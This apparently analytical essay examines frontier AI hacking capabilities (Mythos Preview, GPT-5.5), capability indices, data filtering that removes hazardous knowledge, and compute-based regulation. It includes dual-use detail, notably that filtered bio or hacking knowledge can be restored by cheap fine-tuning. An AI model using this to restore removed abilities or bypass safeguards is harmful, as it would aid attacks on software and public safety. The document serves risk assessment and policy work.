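Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose AI model that can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic had used it to find thousands of serious weaknesses that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic wanted them to be able to repair their systems before other companies had equally capable models.

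*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the skill "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The Glasswing announcement also attributes the skill to coding and reasoning. Anthropic's system card, the technical report released with the model, describes the training data only in broad terms and mentions nothing specific to hacking. It attributes the model's overall gains to advances by human researchers but withholds the details.

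Outsiders cannot check this account, and the word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that training taught hacking skills indirectly. An AI model that practises writing and repairing programs also learns much of what a hacker needs. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that the improvements that help the model fix weaknesses also help it exploit them. So the "general" improvement may have been concentrated in programming and related skills, with much less progress elsewhere.

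OpenAI's results give the account some support. Its GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was also unusually good at hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw both models as part of a trend in which hacking skill is a by-product of better programming and autonomy.

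### From a weakness to a working attack

Anthropic's claim covered both skills a cyberattack needs: finding a mistake in a program, and writing an exploit that uses it to gain something, such as control of the computer. Many mistakes never lead to a useful exploit. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old mistake in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, but Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to do more with it than crash the program.

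Earlier AI models were much better at finding weaknesses than at exploiting them. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model two months earlier. The last two tests come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Carlini and colleagues and the system card.

| Test | What counts as success | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
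|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Crashing a program through a described weakness | 67% | 83% |
| Open-source programs | A basic crash | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source programs | Full control of the program | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox 147 | Running forbidden code | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| ExploitGym | Running forbidden code, 898 cases | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench | Running forbidden code, 41 cases | 0 | 21 |

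Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many basic crashes as its predecessor, but on most of the tasks that required a complete exploit, it succeeded at least ten times as often. Anthropic ran both models in all of these tests, but university researchers led the work on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, and the ExploitBench team verified Anthropic's results.

Anthropic ran the Firefox test with several of the browser's defences switched off, and nearly every success relied on the same two weaknesses. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. In all, it could exploit four different weaknesses, while Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. The 181 successes therefore show that the model had become reliable, but they are much less informative about how many kinds of weakness it could exploit. ExploitBench leaves standard defences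 on, which makes it a harder test in that respect.

### Why the gain in finding weaknesses is less clear

Companies reported far more serious weaknesses after Mythos Preview was released. *The Epoch Brief* of July 2026 reports a finding by Luke Emberson, a researcher at Epoch AI, that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the release. But the organisations had also begun to search much harder, partly with $100 million of free use from Anthropic.

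More searching can find more weaknesses even if the AI model is no better. Suppose each run of a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular weakness. A hundred runs would find it 10% of the time, and a thousand runs 63% of the time. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, used a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. One run found a 27-year-old mistake. That run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

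A fair comparison would give an old and a new AI model the same budget and the same programs. Epoch AI found no public test of this kind that was still hard for leading models. The nearest substitute is a private Anthropic test in which models look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, and must at least cause a crash to succeed. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic released seven weeks later. Mythos Preview's improvement on this test is real but modest compared with the results for complete exploits.

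Results from the curl project, whose software transfers data over the internet, are another reason for doubt. Curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity weakness and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl may have had so few weaknesses left that even a much better model would have found little.

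AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small AI models that anyone can download recognised several of the weaknesses Anthropic had presented. Recognising a weakness that someone else has already found is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, but the result still suggests that the ability to recognise such weaknesses was not new in April.

Epoch AI concludes that AI models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in sorting them. It raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could try to build an exploit and see whether the weakness was real. It also judged severity well. Human experts who checked 198 of its reports for Anthropic agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Better sorting saves defenders a great deal of time, and would save attackers time too.

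### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI built the Cyber ECI to combine such results into one number. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the calculation. The general ECI contains almost no hacking tests, so Epoch AI first adds the hacking benchmarks to the general ones and estimates the difficulty and slope of every benchmark together. It then holds those values fixed and re-estimates each AI model's capability using only its hacking scores. The result is on the same scale as the general ECI, as are the separate scores for mathematics and software engineering.

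The June 2026 analysis of Mythos Preview used about 15 sets of hacking tests, and the current version uses 34 benchmarks. Most of them measure how well AI models develop exploits or carry out attacks, so the Cyber ECI provides little information about how well models find weaknesses. Only one of the original tests was specifically about defence.

Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the hacking trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. At the ECI's usual 14 points a year, seven months is about 8 points. The evidence that both models beat the trend is fairly strong, but because the intervals overlap, the index alone gives weaker evidence that Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5.

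The Cyber ECI can show a jump like this one, but not whether hacking has been improving faster than other skills over the long run, because Epoch AI scales each field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. If hacking ability had grown steadily at twice the speed of everything else since 2024, the Cyber ECI would still have risen by about 14 points a year.

### How an early version and easy tests hid the gap

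At first, many people thought GPT-5.5 had already caught up with Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's results on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, but GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter hacking exercises. Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to match its model, but OpenAI seemed to have done it in weeks.

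AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved before Anthropic finished training it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version later completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, which no AI model had done before, in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts per model, two equally good models would quite often differ by three successes, so these results matter mainly because they agree with the larger tests.

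The other problem was that many of the tests were too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench exercises that Anthropic ran, in all ten trials. Suppose two AI models have hacking abilities of 158 and 166 on the ECI's scale. Under the ECI formula, they would score 96% and 99% on a test with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.25, so a reader would think they were equally capable. On a test with a difficulty of 165 and the same slope, they would score 15% and 56%. ExploitGym and ExploitBench were hard enough to show such a gap, but they appeared only after Anthropic had announced the model.

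Harder tests still leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the AI model starts with access to them. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that current tests measure only the "bare bones fundamentals". Armadin has an interest in this view because it sells tougher testing, but AISI also plans to add active defences to its simulations.

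### A spike or a general rise

A jump on the Cyber ECI is a spike only if the model's general ability did not jump as far. Dramatic gains on a single test can't show whether this is the case, because a fairly smooth rise in ability can look like a sudden jump when a test is near the bottom of its S-shaped curve. For example, Epoch AI assumes that a full exploit is possible in about 584 of ExploitGym's 898 cases. On that assumption, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2.6% of the possible cases and Mythos Preview in 27%. If ExploitGym had a slope of 0.25, this tenfold increase would require a gain of only 10.5 points, or nine months of ordinary progress.

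Mythos Preview's general ECI can't be compared directly with its Cyber ECI because Epoch AI's table of general scores has no entry for it among the releases of April 2026. Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model that followed it in June, offers a rough upper limit. A straight line through the record-setting general scores from September 2024 to March 2026 reaches 158.8 on the day of Anthropic's announcement. Fable 5 scored 162.5. If Mythos Preview had already been as capable as its successor, it would have been 3.7 points above the line, or about three months ahead. Given the margin of error in Fable 5's score, that lead could be anywhere from less than one month to about six.

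GPT-5.5 allows a more direct comparison. Its general score of 158.7 was about level with the general trend line, which had reached 159.4 by its release date, but the model was about three months ahead in hacking.

Anthropic saw a larger general gain in its own data. Its internal version of the ECI uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. The system card compares how fast Anthropic's best score rose before and after a chosen date, and progress became 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on the date. An outside analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, gives a smaller figure in its opening paragraph than in its title, describing half a year's progress in two months. Those two figures put Mythos Preview roughly four to six months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend.

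| AI model | Hacking, against the trend | General ability, against all developers | General ability, against its own developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 months ahead | At most about 3 months ahead | 4 to 6 months ahead |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 months ahead | About level | Not calculated |

Whether Mythos Preview's hacking ability stands out depends partly on the comparison. It does beside all leading AI models, but less so beside earlier Claude models, because Mythos Preview's general ability rose almost as far above their trend as its hacking did. The technology writer Ramez Naam made a similar point soon after the release, Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3*. Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale and found that Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, which broke Anthropic's trend but not the industry's. The AI safety researcher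 Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the analysis was meaningful. Mowshowitz thought it was, but preferred to compare Claude with earlier Claude models, since successive versions tend to share the same weaknesses.

Few of the benchmarks in Anthropic's internal index were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic acknowledges that another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. If many of the private benchmarks test programming, the index would also rise as a model improved at the skills closest to hacking. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists Mythos Preview's internal score as 159.2, which is on a different scale from GPT-5.5's public score of 158.7, so the two can't be compared.

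These figures suggest that Mythos Preview's general ability rose and its hacking ability rose further. Measured against all developers, the difference is nearly 5 points, or about four months of progress, though the margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be zero. A gap of that size would not be unusual, since GPT-6 Astra later had a six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering. This one mattered more because it was in hacking and came just as AI models were starting to complete whole attacks.

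The comparison does not show what caused the gap. It could have come from extra practice at programming, or from a general gain that happened to help most with long, difficult tasks. Anthropic could have used a general score as a warning, because it could see a break in its own trend, which was a good reason to test every dangerous skill again. A regulator comparing companies in April would have seen a model roughly level with its rivals, and would have learned about the model's hacking ability only from hacking tests.

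### How fast hacking ability has grown

AISI measures time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for other tasks. Unlike the Cyber ECI, these time horizons can be used to compare the long-run pace of progress in hacking with that in other skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable, but this understates what the newest models can do.

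In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Doubling every 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not yet know whether their results are the start of a faster trend or a single break from the old one.

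AISI's tasks may be too short to tell. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Because both models pass the test almost perfectly, it cannot show how far their abilities extend or which of them is better. AISI also timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

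Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested AI models with the help of ten security professionals, estimated a similar pace. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019.

Before April, models seem to have improved at ordinary programming about as quickly as at hacking. AISI calculates from METR's measurements that the time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, slightly faster than AISI's February figure for hacking. This fits Anthropic's explanation, and a software engineering score might therefore have tracked the danger better than a composite that also includes mathematics and images.

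### Later Claude and GPT models

Anthropic's next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, was released nine days after the announcement and did not continue the jump. It was only about one point above the trend from before Mythos Preview on the internal index, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in the comments on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did not advance beyond Mythos Preview either.

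On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which requires AI models to complete attacks from beginning to end, Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of its runs and Mythos Preview 29.2%. Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro had completed none. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7%, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview.

The split between public Fable models and restricted Mythos models began in June. Anthropic blocked high-risk hacking and biology tasks in Fable 5, and did the same in September with Fable 5.1. Only vetted users could access Mythos 5.1 directly. In October Anthropic widened its programme for security professionals, with three levels of access covering Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

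OpenAI's general scores also kept rising. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 161.1 in July, and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 in October. Those scores don't show how good the newer models are at hacking, but the old trend suggests roughly when Mythos Preview's hacking ability would become ordinary. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, so the trend would reach its level around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 given the full margin of error.

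Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, are close behind the leading models at hacking. In July AISI found that the best of them was GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on long attacks, which put it 4 to 7 months behind the leaders. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. The general ECI would have predicted GLM-5.2's hacking ability quite well, since its score of 152.0 lies between Opus 4.5's 150.0 and Opus 4.6's 155.0.

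## AI systems trained away from, or only for, one field

AI models from different companies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether hacking ability depends on general ability. A better test is to change the training data for one field and see how the model's abilities change in that field and in others. Several developers and research groups have done this, some by removing a field's data from training and others by adding it.

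### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026, got steadily better at exploiting software weaknesses as training continued. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

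Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, and Anthropic said something similar about Mythos Preview. But Moonshot's training mix included security tasks, so training that a developer calls general can still include a lot of hacking practice.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed weaknesses in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run forbidden code. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

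| AI model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the skill in place. If this test had a slope of 0.25 on the ECI's scale, the cuts would have lowered the model's hacking ability by about 3 points, or less than three months of ordinary progress. The released model would still be almost 9 points better at hacking than Kimi K3.

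Both accounts give the uncut version's score only for hacking, so they don't show whether the cuts also lowered the model's general ability. Any such loss was too small to put the model far behind the leaders. According to Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website, the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own benchmark of long programming tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3.

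In that last comparison, the hacking score more than doubled even though Moonshot had taken out the hacking material, so most of the gain probably came from better programming and more persistence at long tasks. But someone who saw only the five-point rise in the programming score would not have expected such a large gain in hacking. The two tests may differ in how steeply scores rise with ability, which would explain part of the contrast. Moonshot's search may also have missed some hacking material, and because the company built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, the new model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

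AISI also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro had considerable skill left. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes AISI's tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the older ones. Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the restricted model Anthropic had released in June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

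NIST, the US standards agency, published results in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step cyberattack on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this weakness to an allegation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot trained K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks high-risk hacking in Fable, so a model trained on Fable's answers would get many examples of good programming but few of hacking. If the allegation is true, K3's weakness could be an accidental case of skill removal. But it is only an allegation, and K3 could be weak at hacking for other reasons.

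### Filtering biology out from the start

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) made its cuts at the very beginning of training, whereas Moonshot made them fairly late. It trained several 6.9-billion-parameter AI models from scratch with the same design, changing only the data. This is close to the experiment that could separate the "deep" and "contingent" explanations of general ability.

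The researchers used another AI model to list terms common in texts about hazardous biology, then searched every training document for them. The strong filter removed any document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage, but in the final stage it removed only the flagged documents that a small classifier also marked as hazardous, which was 4.96% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total, so the filtered models' training repeated a little of their data.

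The filtered models had little of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP's biology questions measure, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The contingent explanation therefore looks right for this kind of knowledge. A composite of ordinary benchmarks could not have distinguished a model that had the hazardous knowledge from one that lacked it.

However, these models were weak, so they had less ability to lose than a leading model would. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Guessing scores 25%, so a model that could answer a third of the questions and guessed the rest would also average 50%. The filter is also more likely to harm performance in neighbouring subjects, such as ordinary virology, than in unrelated ones, and general benchmarks contain few questions on these neighbouring subjects.

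*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies this damage to neighbouring subjects, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject to remove while trying to preserve the rest of biology. Its filter works on individual tokens instead of whole documents. AI models can learn a lot from a short passage in an otherwise harmless document, so a filter that deletes whole documents must also discard a lot of harmless text to catch such passages.

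Filtering also did not stop the models from using hazardous information given to them, for example through a search tool, even though they could no longer recall it themselves. A WMDP score obtained without search would therefore make a filtered model look safer than it would be with internet access.

### How much it costs to undo

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so the removal of knowledge has to withstand further training. Methods that try to erase knowledge after a model has been trained usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much training as the best of the other methods O'Brien and colleagues tested could withstand.

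This is a big improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to undo the filter would cost less than $100, and perhaps only $50. They note that this assumes the attacker already has suitable text to train on, and that some attackers don't know how to train a language model. Since almost anyone could pay for the computing, the protection comes mostly from the scarcity of data and skill.

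Developers may be able to make a removed ability more expensive to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression, in which training repeatedly pushes the model away from correctly predicting unwanted text, in this case medical papers. A suppressed model with one billion parameters needed more than 20 times as much further training as a merely filtered one to catch up with an unfiltered model. If the same factor applied to the $50 estimate, restoring the ability would cost about $1,000, which is still cheap. Suppression also somewhat worsens performance on the text the developer wants to keep, although this trade-off improved as the models got larger.

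### Beam's low chemistry score

A low score in a dangerous field doesn't prove that a developer removed anything. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an American open-weight model that scored 62.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions. GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, GLM-5.2 77.5% and Kimi K3 77%. A gap of about 15 points on 408 questions would very rarely occur by chance.

Beam's general ability does not seem low enough to explain the gap. Reflection AI calls Beam competitive with GLM-5.2, though a company's description of its own product is weak evidence. Beam may be somewhat weaker in science as a whole, since it came eighth of 13 AI models on a test of general molecular biology, scoring 48.5% to Kimi K3's 59.3%. But its rank varied widely within biology. It came first on a test about human pathogens with 61%, though four other models were within a point of it, and eleventh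 in a practical exercise in designing DNA fragments.

Filtering is not an obvious explanation either. The filters that Reflection AI describes for Beam's main training data covered duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and the company plans filters for particular harms only for future models. It did exclude material such as malware from training, but it mentions no equivalent for chemistry. Beam's training data may just have contained less chemistry. The test's format could also matter, because it takes whichever letter the model rates most likely immediately after the question. Models built to reason at length get no chance to do so, which may lower some models' scores more than others.

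Beam's first place on the pathogen test also did not mean that it gave beginners much help. Reflection AI asked 20 people without a science education to plan a hazardous virology project on paper, half of them using Beam and half using Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person earned most of the Kimi group's points. The trial was far too small to rank the two models.

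### Taking a skill out and putting it back

Good before-and-after figures are easier to find for protein language models than for chatbots and coding assistants tuned for a dangerous field. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in hidden amino acids much as a text model learns to fill in missing words. Maiwald and colleagues trained them at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations that laboratories had already measured.

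At the largest model size, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average rank correlation between predictions and measurements by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, and the filter made hardly any difference for some other families. A developer who saw only the average might think that the filter had weakened the model's predictions for every virus family.

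Comparing model sizes also shows how much skill carries over from other proteins to viral ones. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for filtered ones, or 36% as much (95% interval 13% to 60%). So a model trained without viral proteins still gets better at predicting them as it grows, but it misses most of the gain that unfiltered models make. For non-viral proteins, filtered models gained 99% as much as unfiltered ones.

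Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the sequences they had removed. This restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. Other abilities declined slightly. In models with 650 million parameters, the retraining closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 in prediction error for viral proteins and raised the error for other proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, at most about 7% of the gain.

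Such a change would barely affect an index that averaged the results for ten groups of proteins, only one of them viral. If the viral result improved by 0.4 and each of the others worsened by 0.02, the index would improve by only 0.022.

### Facts and skills

So far, knowledge of a narrow subject seems easier to remove from an AI model than hacking ability. This may be because a model can't work out the result of a particular experiment from general principles and has to read it somewhere, whereas writing an exploit depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. A developer who wanted to remove hacking ability completely might therefore have to remove much of the programming skill that many customers pay for.

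I would be cautious about this comparison if the two main cases were the only evidence, because they differ in much more than their subject.

Moonshot made its cuts after Kimi K3 had finished its main training, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as their models. Moonshot tested whether its model could carry out a task, whereas WMDP tests whether a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly. For a fairer comparison, researchers could filter out hacking material from the start of training, or test whether a biology-filtered model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment.

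The evidence so far suggests that larger AI models are not better at reasoning their way around missing facts. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering training data weakened larger models more than smaller ones, and they cite two studies of language models with the same result. But the language models in those two studies had at most 5 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3.

A composite score overstates the danger of a model if its developer has removed knowledge of a dangerous subject, which leads to some unnecessary testing. If someone has added such knowledge, the score understates the danger, and a dangerous model may go untested. When a model's weights are open, an outsider can put the removed knowledge back for little money.

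### Systems that have no general score

Some AI systems that could help with weapons have no general capability score. Systems for designing proteins, genomes or molecules take sequences or chemical structures as input, and most can't process written exam questions. They would have no results on ordinary benchmarks, so an index like the ECI could not rate them. An index could be built from biological tasks alone, but it could hide a single hazardous skill, just as the average over ten groups of proteins does.

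In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had taken drug-discovery software that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it search for them instead. Within hours, it proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The researchers didn't make any of them, and making a weapon takes far more than a list of predictions. But the software had no broad abilities, so a general capability score would not have revealed the danger.

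Gupta and Reddie (2026) make a similar argument about military systems in *The LLM Mirage*. They note that Ukraine's armed forces use AI models with only millions of parameters, on modest hardware, and conclude that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Their main examples are models that recognise objects in images, which are better evidence that small models can matter in war than that small models can help make a pathogen.

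Developers of biological AI systems have mostly relied on filtering training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues note that further training on the excluded genomes improved some of Evo 2's potentially hazardous abilities. Their own results suggest that someone with the right data could cheaply improve such abilities in similar systems.

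Danger can depend on an AI system's strongest skill, and a specialist system is the extreme case. Suppose a specialist succeeds at the first step of the earlier three-step task with probability 0.95 and can't do the other two. Its average is 0.32, about half that of AI models A and B, and it never finishes the task by itself. But the person who succeeds at each step with probability 0.8 would finish with probability 0.61 using the specialist, compared with 0.58 using B and 0.51 alone.

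A beginner with a 0.2 chance of success at each step gains much less from the specialist model and may not know how to run it. Even with its help, the beginner's chance of finishing is 0.04. A general AI model could supply some of what the beginner lacks. If the beginner used the specialist for the first step and A for the second and third, the chance of finishing would be 0.34, compared with 0.22 using A alone.

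## Rules and company policies that rely on overall measures

Regulators usually have to decide which AI models need close attention before anyone has tested them for dangerous abilities. The EU and California both base this decision on how much compute a developer used to train the model. Compute and composite capability scores rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.965 among the base models that Ren and colleagues studied. A rule based on compute can therefore miss the same spikes in dangerous abilities as a rule based on a composite score.

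### Compute thresholds in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The Act classifies such a model as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the legal text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

Training an AI model is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter for each training token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would take 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above it.

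A developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model crossing the line or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Otherwise it must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

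California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a new AI model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, but they choose the tests and thresholds themselves. State officials cannot apply the law to a smaller model because it has one dangerous skill, although a state department will review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

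President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The largest version of Evo 2, a narrow model trained on genomes, took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 22 times the order's biological threshold but less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and neither the EU nor California has an equivalent lower threshold.

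Compute also does not measure what an AI model learned. O'Brien and colleagues used about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train each of their filtered and unfiltered models, so no compute threshold could distinguish those with hazardous biological knowledge from those without it.

Rules based on overall measures can also miss small amounts of retraining. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification of an AI model counts as a new model under the law. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the original training compute. Restoring the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out might take little more than 1/1,800 as much text as the original training.

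### How the EU can reach an AI model below its line

The European Commission can designate an AI model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, reproduces the criteria. They include the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. They also mention models that take biological sequences as input. The Commission's guidance adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

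This route could cover an AI model with a spike, but only if the model is general-purpose, so a system that only designs proteins may fall outside it. The model's capabilities or impact must also be equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the Act, it is unclear whether one skill at that level is enough. The Commission would also have to find out about the skill, and developers of models below the threshold have no duty under these rules to look for it.

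The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations may also cover too many ordinary AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a 2025 statement by the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code. They had assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising it or adding measures of capability. The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), but the consolidated text from July 2026 keeps the same threshold.

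### Reasoning from a safe AI model to a similar one

The code is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a developer classify a new AI model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to one risk, such as cyberattacks. The reference must either have reached the market before the code came out or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer also has to know it well, so it will usually be one of the developer's own models. The new model has to meet three conditions:

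- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on all the relevant light-weight benchmarks.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in design or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The developer can then skip testing by independent outsiders for that risk. Under another rule in the *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025, an unofficial online copy), the developer need not publish a summary of its risk report. It still has to assess the model itself.

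The second condition is stricter than a comparison of averages. An AI model should not be more dangerous than the reference if it is no better at any ability that contributes to a harm and its safeguards are as strong, however uneven the two profiles are. Equal averages don't support that conclusion, because A and B had the same average in the earlier three-step task, but only B helped the person who was fairly good at every step.

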